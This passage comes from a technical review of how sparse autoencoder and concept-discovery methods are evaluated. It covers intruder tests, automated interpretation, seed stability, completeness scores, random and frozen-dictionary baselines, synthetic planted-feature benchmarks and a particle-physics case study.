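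Those results matter because ECO-Concept had an advantage on the automatic measures. During training, one language model summarises each concept and another uses the summary to highlight matching words in new texts. The loss penalises concepts whose highlighted words differ from the words the classifier attends to. Language models also helped to compute some of the paper's automatic scores, so high values on those scores partly reflect the training objective. The participants in the intruder test had no part in the training.

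An intruder test can still miss redundancy, because ten copies of one clear concept could all pass as long as the intruder comes from outside the group. On tweets, ConceptSHAP scored almost as well as ECO-Concept on the intruder test (85% and 87%), but a language model judged only 30% of ConceptSHAP's concepts to be distinct.

The result also depends on where the intruder comes from. In the similar test by Laina and colleagues, participants were less accurate and agreed with one another less when the wrong image came from the most similar cluster. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of how the intruders were chosen. The examples also usually come from the top of the activation range, so a latent that fires strongly on dogs and weakly on many unrelated things, such as lamps and bridges, would pass easily.

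### Describe, then predict

Language models can also take the place of the participants. Automated interpretation usually has four steps:

1. Collect inputs on which the latent fires, often with some on which it doesn't.
2. Ask a language model to describe what sets off the latent.
3. Give the description to a language model, together with new inputs, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.
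4. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activations.

The comparison can be a correlation with activation strength or a count of correct yes-or-no answers. Both measure something close to a label match, except that a model writes the label after seeing the examples.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this to SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M. They tested each description on 100 texts where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't. The average score was 0.72. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

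A test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts is too easy for vague descriptions. Suppose a latent fires on one text in 1,000, always on citations of Supreme Court cases, and its description is "legal text", which fits 2% of all texts. In a test with 100 texts of each kind, the description is right for all the firing texts and wrong for only about two of the others, so it is about 99% accurate. But in ordinary text, the latent fires on only one in 20 of the texts that the description fits. A fairer test would include more legal texts on which the latent does not fire.

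The description also depends heavily on which examples the model is given. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT seemed to share one theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. If steps 1 and 3 use the same dataset, a description that holds only for that dataset will get a good score.

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, found that the choice matters even within one dataset. They had GPT-4.1 describe concepts found in computer-generated faces, microscope slides of tissue and satellite images, and used F1 to score its predictions on new images. They varied which active images it saw:

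| Images shown as examples | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The very strongest | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Random ones from the strongest 10% | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Random ones from the strongest half | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Random ones from the strongest 90% | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

Examples that activated a latent strongly worked best for faces, but those that activated it most strongly were the worst choice for tissue and satellite images. Meissen and colleagues suggest that extreme examples in real data are often outliers. For instance, a latent for pale staining may activate most strongly on an empty slide, and a model shown only empty slides will describe the wrong thing.

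Showing more examples helped on all three datasets. For faces, F1 rose from 48% with one example to 61% with 24. Contrasting examples were less reliable. Edited images that differed only in the concept gave the best descriptions of faces, where a feature such as glasses can be removed, but they did worse than random images on the other two datasets. Some concepts, such as open water in a satellite picture, are hard to remove because it is unclear what should replace them.

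Meissen and colleagues treat 50% as the level of guessing, which makes these F1 scores look more impressive than they are. The test images are balanced, so always answering "yes" would score 67%, just as an always-on latent does. Precision is more informative here. With random contrasting images, it was 70% to 72% on the three datasets, compared with 50% for always answering "yes", so the descriptions do carry some information.

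A low score can also reflect the latent rather than the description. Meissen and colleagues used supervised directions for face attributes with known names, and scored the correct names in the same way as the generated descriptions. The correct names reached only 88%, because the directions were imperfect. The generated descriptions reached 85%, so better descriptions could have raised the score only slightly.

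### Agreement between training runs

Stability scores measure how repeatable the learned features are. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

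Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. SAEs with the basic $\lambda$ penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

The latents found in only one run were harder to describe on average, but many were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single run misses many interpretable latents and that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

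Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what the missing latents contribute. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents each. For each latent in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average share was about 0.75, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

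This figure is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match. Both studies also used a fairly loose threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees between matched directions. At that angle, one direction accounts for only half of the other's squared length.

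The unstable latents mattered little individually. Because they fired less often, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four of them for every stable one, but this still reduced reconstruction quality and text prediction accuracy much less than switching off the stable ones did. The descriptions of unstable latents tended to be about spelling and punctuation, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

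The unstable latents were more repeatable as a group than individually. Their directions were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, which was similar across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that latents from different runs often cover the same region but divide it up differently, like two choices of axes for a round cloud of points. Comparing latents one by one would then understate how repeatable the results are. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, and a random region of that size would contain 60% of a direction's squared length on average, so some of the overlap is expected by chance.

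### When agreement is built in

Fel and colleagues tried to make SAEs more stable by tying each concept to the data. In their Archetypal SAE, every concept direction must be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so they first reduce them to 32,000 k-means centres, the rows of a matrix $C$. The relaxed version learns the dictionary

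$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets concepts move slightly away from the averages. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity after the best pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $m$ concepts:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

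On DINOv2, the relaxed Archetypal SAE and a TopK SAE both had a fidelity ($R^2$) of about 89%, but stability was 0.93 for the Archetypal SAE and 0.54 for the TopK SAE.

This agreement may come partly from the design. In the pseudocode that Fel and colleagues published, the centres are fixed, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ starts at zero, so each concept begins as one of the centres. Two runs that share the same centres therefore start with the same dictionary whatever the seed, and they could agree because neither moved far from it. Recomputing the centres from different samples of the data would be a stricter test.

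Fel and colleagues also compared the dictionaries with the final layer of image classifiers, which has one direction for each class. For dictionaries of 32,000 concepts from a vision transformer, the average similarity between a class direction and the closest concept was 0.50 for the relaxed Archetypal SAE and 0.29 for the TopK SAE. This suggests that the relaxed Archetypal SAE's concepts are closer to what the classifier uses, although k-means centres of ImageNet photographs may lie close to the class averages anyway.

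Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, is a clearer example of built-in agreement. Another group had matched latents between Gemma Scope SAEs on neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the developers that all the SAEs had started from the same random seed, and they think the successful matches probably depended on this.

Using different seeds rules out only a shared seed as the cause of agreement between two runs. The runs still share the data, the loss and the design of the SAE, any of which can produce the same error in both. With absorption, for example, two runs could easily agree on a latent for "starts with S, except in 'short'". Agreement between different *methods*, such as an SAE and NMF, would be stronger evidence because they share fewer assumptions.

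### Whether the model uses the concepts

None of the scores for single latents above shows that the model relies on a concept. The completeness score that Yeh and colleagues introduced along with ConceptSHAP tests whether a set of concepts is enough to do the model's task. Let $v(x)$ be the amounts of the concepts in input $x$. The researchers train a small network $g$ to turn these amounts back into an activation, and $h$, the remaining layers of the original model, makes a prediction from it. The score is

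$$\eta = \frac{\max_g P\big[y = \arg\max h(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max f(x)\big] - a_r},$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $f$ is the full model and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means that predictions from the concepts alone are as accurate as the model's own, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

The target is the task label $y$, not the model's prediction. Suppose a model with two possible answers is right 80% of the time and the predictions from the concepts are right 74% of the time. Completeness is then (0.74 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.8, but the two sets of predictions could agree on anywhere from 54% to 94% of inputs, depending on how many mistakes they share. Replacing $y$ with the model's own prediction would measure how well the concepts explain the model.

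Completeness also doesn't measure whether the concepts are readable. If the concepts are the neurons themselves, $g$ can return the activation unchanged and the score is 1. A high score is therefore interesting only when there are few concepts.

ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness score among the concepts. It adds them one at a time in every possible order and credits each with its average improvement to the score. Suppose "worst" and "awful" carry the same information, and either one alone gives a completeness of 0.8. Each improves the score by 0.8 when it comes first and by nothing when it comes second, so each gets 0.4. If each concept were scored by how much completeness drops when it is removed from the full set, both would get zero, because the remaining concept carries the same information.

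Removal tests are nevertheless common because they are simple. They don't all have the same target:

| Test | What the output is compared with |
|---|---|
| Completeness (Yeh and colleagues) | The correct label |
| Removing concepts in order of importance (Alshami and colleagues) | The correct label |
| Switching off stable or unstable latents (Gerasimov and colleagues) | The word that really comes next in the text |
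| Switching off one concept (Le Bail and colleagues) | The model's own earlier decision |

Alshami and colleagues rank concepts by how much removing each one changes the score for the correct class, then remove them in that order and plot the accuracy. For most of the five models, accuracy collapsed after a few concepts were removed, but CFM's declined more slowly on birds and on PartImageNet. A sharp collapse shows that the evidence is concentrated in a few concepts. Alshami and colleagues also treat it as a sign of completeness, but other concepts could still be missing. CFM's slower decline could mean that several of its concepts overlap. The classifiers in this test were built on the discovered concepts, so the result applies to those classifiers and not to how CLIP or DINO uses the concepts internally.

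Sun and colleagues tested use by asking people to predict the model's output. On beer reviews, participants predicted it correctly 81% of the time from the text alone and 98% of the time with ECO-Concept's explanations. On news articles, accuracy rose from 71% to 87%. ECO-Concept's classifier receives only the total strength of each concept, so its predictions must depend on the concepts. But highlighting "delicious" may help people guess the prediction because the word is a strong hint, even if they don't understand the concept behind it.

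## Random baselines and synthetic data as checks on the scores

A score meant to show that a dictionary contains concepts a network has learned should fall when nothing has been learned. Researchers test this with null baselines, which remove learning from one part of the process and leave the rest unchanged. If an SAE's latents score 0.90 on a trained network and 0.89 on one with random weights, the 0.90 may be correct, but it isn't evidence that the network learned those concepts in training.

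| Null baseline | What stays real | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random model weights | The input data and the dictionary's training | The score reflects the data or the network's design, not what the network learned |
| Untrained dictionary | The trained network and its activations | Random directions are enough to get the score |
| Partly frozen dictionary | The trained network and the training of the other parts of the dictionary | The frozen part did not have to be learned |
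| Shuffled activations or labels | How often each value or label occurs | The score does not depend on how neurons work together, or on which inputs carry the label |

Each baseline rules out only one explanation for a high score, so a score can pass one baseline and fail another. If a baseline also scores high, the score can't be used to tell whether the discovered concepts are real, but this doesn't prove that they are false.

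### Interpretable latents in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each model. The first version had the model's weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third also had new random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's vector.

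A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. To test each description, the model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one.

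The descriptions of the random networks' latents can be accurate. Even a random network starts with a distinct vector for each word, and that vector is the same every time the word appears. The network scrambles these vectors but doesn't erase the differences between them. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on "serendipitous", and a description that names the word will predict the latent well. The noise control scores lower because it breaks this link between words and vectors.

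Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens, and this did not change much in later layers. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. The automated scores did not reflect this difference. But the spread can't replace those scores, because it was also high for the noise control, whose latents had no consistent meaning.

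The result may be partly specific to language, where many concepts correspond to rare words. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork, for example, depends on the positions of several pieces, so a random network could not get it from a single input token.

Karvonen and colleagues then ran more of SAEBench's tests, using SAEs with 16,000 latents on Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. Automated interpretation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Sparse probing, which predicts a label from a few latents, and spurious correlation removal both separated the two models clearly. On the untrained model, probing the latents worked about as well as probing single neurons, or worse.

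Part of that gap comes from the networks rather than the dictionaries. A probe on the full activations was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so the random model's SAE had less information available. Differences like this also make some scores hard to compare between networks. The random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether switching off one class's latents leaves the other classes unaffected. Karvonen and colleagues caution that this score measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and that the random model's probes started from a lower accuracy.

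A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Karvonen and other researchers accepted the results but thought the automated interpretation procedure partly explained them. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs might learn features of the data rather than of the model.

### Untrained dictionaries

For their baselines, Klotz and colleagues kept the trained vision model but left the dictionary untrained. On CLIP, they compared their trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Only two kinds of score, their matching score and TAPAScore, dropped clearly for both baselines on both birds and everyday scenes. TAPAScore, which measures whether matched latents respond when an image edit adds or removes the labelled concept, fell almost to zero.

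The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's images are, hardly changed. This may be because similar images have similar activations, so even a random direction tends to respond to images that have something in common. The Feature Monosemanticity Score separated trained from untrained SAEs on everyday scenes but not on birds. A third score, CKNNA, measures whether images that are neighbours in the original activations remain neighbours in the SAE's codes. It was higher for the untrained SAE, so a high value doesn't show that a dictionary has learned anything.

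These results support the matching score and TAPAScore, but the test is fairly easy. An untrained SAE has learned nothing, so a trained SAE's higher score shows only that training helped somewhere. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the two monosemanticity scores were meant for single latents, not for averaging over a whole dictionary.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains. He trained four quite different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents switched off, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both got worse as training went on. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that 500 latents are too many for a person to examine. But even with only ten switched off, the spurious correlation removal score fell during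 training for two of the four SAEs.

Spurious correlation removal clearly separated a trained network from a random one, but it sometimes ranked a less trained dictionary above a more trained one. Chanin recommends against using either of these scores to evaluate SAEs.

### Planted features

With artificial activations, researchers know the right answer because they put it there. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation as

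$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents. These are the correct numbers, which nobody knows for a real network.

To measure recovery, they took the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the closest latent direction:

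$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

The similarity threshold was 0.8, which is demanding because the closest of 3,200 random directions would have a similarity of only about a third.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. An SAE can reconstruct activations without learning the right directions because there are so many ways to choose 20 latents from 3,200 that, in only 100 dimensions, some combination usually comes fairly close.

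In a second version, some features appeared in one activation out of 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Counting every feature equally makes these results look worse than they are, because the rarest features hardly ever appear. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all appearances, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. If TopK recovered exactly the most common features, the ones it missed account for only about 1% of appearances, and learning them would have done little to lower its training loss. Still, a researcher looking for something new may care most about the rare features.

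The features in the artificial activations also overlap heavily. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which gives a nearest-neighbour similarity of only 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have about the same overlap as their benchmark if it stored a billion features.

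Their data are also more realistic because some features tend to appear together, and 10,880 features form trees in which a narrow feature can appear only if a broader one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained SAEs with fewer latents (4,096) than features because they expect the same to be true of SAEs on real language models.

None of the five SAE types tested on synthetic data recovered the real features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched them best despite relatively poor reconstruction, a pattern also seen in SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the reverse, with good reconstruction but poor feature recovery. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the activation before choosing the next. The later choices can fit the interference left by overlapping features, which improves reconstruction without identifying more of the real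 features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails when activations really are sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a language model. A method that passes may still fail on a language model, since real activations may not have this form.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. Its average similarity to the planted features was 0.31 with 20 active latents, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but they did not test an ordinary TopK SAE. The two groups used different recovery measures and training settings, so it isn't clear which SAE type is best at finding planted features. Both groups agree that good reconstruction is a poor sign of recovery.

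### Three frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three versions in which part of the dictionary stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training sets only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.
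- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The SAEs had 73,728 latents on Gemma and 131,072 on Llama, and each was trained on 500 million tokens. According to the paper's summary, the baselines matched fully trained SAEs on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The causal editing score comes from SAEBench's RAVEL test, which measures whether an edit can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others.

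Those figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did that well on all of them. These are the averages for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, using the starting weights that the researchers chose for each baseline:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
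| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close to the fully trained SAE on one-latent probing but did badly on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The frozen encoder's latents were much harder to interpret. Only about 30% of them had an automated interpretation score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90.

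The baselines did relatively well on probing at layer 12. At layer 19, the best baseline for JumpReLU scored 0.74 with one latent, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.81.

The causal editing scores understate the gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE. Each score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores near 0 on the first part and near 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly above that, and its gain is roughly a quarter of the trained SAE's. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly have separated them from a random baseline.

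Korznikov and colleagues trained three SAEs of each kind and tested whether the fully trained ones did better. The frozen decoders and encoders were significantly worse in 39 of 48 comparisons on one-latent probing and causal editing, across two models, three layers and two SAE types. The soft-frozen decoder was significantly worse in only two of 12 comparisons. With three runs per group, the tests can easily miss a moderate difference, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equal. Even so, the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs rests largely on the soft-frozen decoder.

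### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder is the least random of the three. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align much more closely with a real concept than a random direction would.

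Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any of the 73,728 starting directions. However, a latent can be useful at a lower similarity.

Both decoder baselines also leave the encoder trainable. On Gemma it has about 170 million weights, and it determines when each latent fires. Automated interpretation and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire and how strongly, not on their decoder directions. An SAE could therefore do well on both tests by learning a latent that detects French text, even if that latent's decoder direction has little to do with French. This makes the frozen encoder a better baseline for these scores.

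Tightening the constraint, so that the directions had to keep a similarity of 0.95 to their starting points, lowered the variance explained from 0.79 to 0.69. It lowered the one-latent probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Fine adjustments to the directions therefore seem to matter more for reconstruction than for probing or causal editing.

The researchers chose this baseline because ordinary SAEs seemed to behave similarly early in training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting points, a pattern they call "lazy training". If directions stay near where they started, two SAEs with the same seed will agree partly because they began with the same directions, which fits the suspicion about the Gemma Scope SAEs.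 But these measurements cover only the first tenth of training, and the fully trained SAE reconstructed its inputs better than the soft-frozen one, so the later movement helped.

### What near-equal scores mean

The small gaps between trained and frozen SAEs could mean that the tests are too weak to detect learning, that trained SAEs learn little, or that random directions in a trained network already carry meaning.

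The best-supported explanation for the similar scores is that the tests are weak, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not a rejection of SAEs. Automated interpretation barely distinguished the trained SAEs from the soft-frozen ones, and it had already failed to distinguish large trained networks from random ones. Its balanced tests also let vague descriptions score well.

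Sparse probing is also too noisy for gaps this small. Chanin ran SAEBench's one-latent test five times on the same SAE, and the results varied so much that two single runs would need to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The reported gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is about 0.03, although averaging over three runs reduces the noise. In a version of the test that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, a difference of only 0.004 is reliable. Repeating the frozen comparison with those tasks would be an easy improvement.

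*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the frozen baselines as evidence that latents can be worse than good reconstruction suggests. The paper's experiments on GPT-2 also suggest this. Allowing 128 active latents instead of 32 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active when a text was reworded without changing its meaning fell from 65% to 50%.

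The planted-feature tests give some support to the idea that SAEs learn little, since most types of SAE missed most of the planted features. The frozen baselines are weaker evidence, because frozen and fully trained SAEs could score equally on tests that cannot detect learning. Where their scores did differ, the fully trained SAEs usually scored higher, and they explained more variance in all 30 comparisons.

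Random directions plausibly carry some meaning. A trained network gives similar activations to related inputs, so a random direction will often separate one group of related inputs from the rest. With 73,728 directions, some will also match a label fairly well by chance. The frozen encoder's one-latent probing score of 0.64 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The frozen encoder's score of 0.64 is no better than the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues found for single neurons on the same layer, even though the frozen encoder offers 32 times as many candidates. The frozen decoder, which has a trained encoder, reached 0.69. This suggests that learning when features should fire contributes more to the probing score than having many random directions does. Testing a frozen dictionary on a random network would show how much of the 0.64 comes from the network's training, but Korznikov and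 colleagues didn't combine the two baselines.

Most of the evidence is about language. On CLIP, Korznikov and colleagues compared by eye, without a score, the images for latents from trained and untrained SAEs. Some trained latents looked clearer at two of the four layers, but many at the other two were ambiguous.

They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three frozen versions on the same data and report the gap for each test. This is sensible as long as the report names which baseline came close, because matching a soft-frozen decoder is much weaker evidence against the SAE than matching a frozen encoder.

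### Controls on a physics network

Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, used several null baselines to study a network that sorts jets, the sprays of particles from simulated proton collisions, into ten types. They trained TopK SAEs on the network's activations for individual particles, then trained matching SAEs on an untrained copy of the network and on shuffled activations, where each neuron's values came from randomly chosen particles. Shuffling preserves each neuron's distribution of values but destroys the relations between neurons.

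Before looking at the results, they set three requirements for a learned concept. Removing the latent had to change the network's output more than removing a comparable random direction. The latent had to track a known physical quantity, such as the mass of a jet, better than latents from the two controls. And a nearly identical latent had to appear in an SAE trained with a different seed. These requirements correspond roughly to use, label match and repeatability.

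Neeraj and Sarkar first compared latents with random directions drawn evenly from the whole 128-dimensional space, which turned out to be too weak a baseline. Between 9% and 63% of ordinary latents beat these directions, when about 5% should have by chance. The network's activations vary mostly along a limited set of directions, so an evenly drawn direction mostly misses the ones that affect the output. Neeraj and Sarkar then switched to random directions with the same spread as the real activations, and also compared each latent with latents from the shuffled control. The same issue affects frozen decoders. On Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK version explained 43% of the variance with evenly drawn directions and 57% with directions that followed the activations' spread.

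In the last particle-level layer, the share of latents that passed each test was:

| Test | Trained network | Shuffled activations | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects the output | 7.5% | 0.37% | 0.27% |
| Tracks a physical quantity | 14.8% | 4.1% | 0.05% |

The trained network's latents clearly contain something that the controls lack. Reconstruction scores did not show this difference, because the SAEs on the untrained network reconstructed its activations at least as well. Repeatability was also misleading, since up to 32% of latents from shuffled activations recurred with another seed, compared with 1% to 9% for the trained network. Shuffling makes the neurons independent of one another, so each SAE tends to assign latents to single neurons, and another run finds the same ones.

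No individual latent passed all three requirements after the researchers corrected for having tested so many, and training on five times as many jets did not help. Before that correction, 917 of the 12,211 latents affected the output, 259 of those also tracked a physical quantity, and 37 of those recurred with another seed. Repeatability was the strictest requirement, eliminating 86% of the latents that had passed the other two.

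Groups of latents did better. When Neeraj and Sarkar simultaneously removed all the latents that tracked jet mass, the network's accuracy fell by 4 to 9 percentage points. Removing random groups with the same number of latents and similar activation strength lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points on average. The result held for all three seeds of each of the three dictionary settings they tested. However, at most 15% of the latents in a jet-mass group had a close counterpart in the group from another seed, so jet mass mattered in every run but was divided into different latents.
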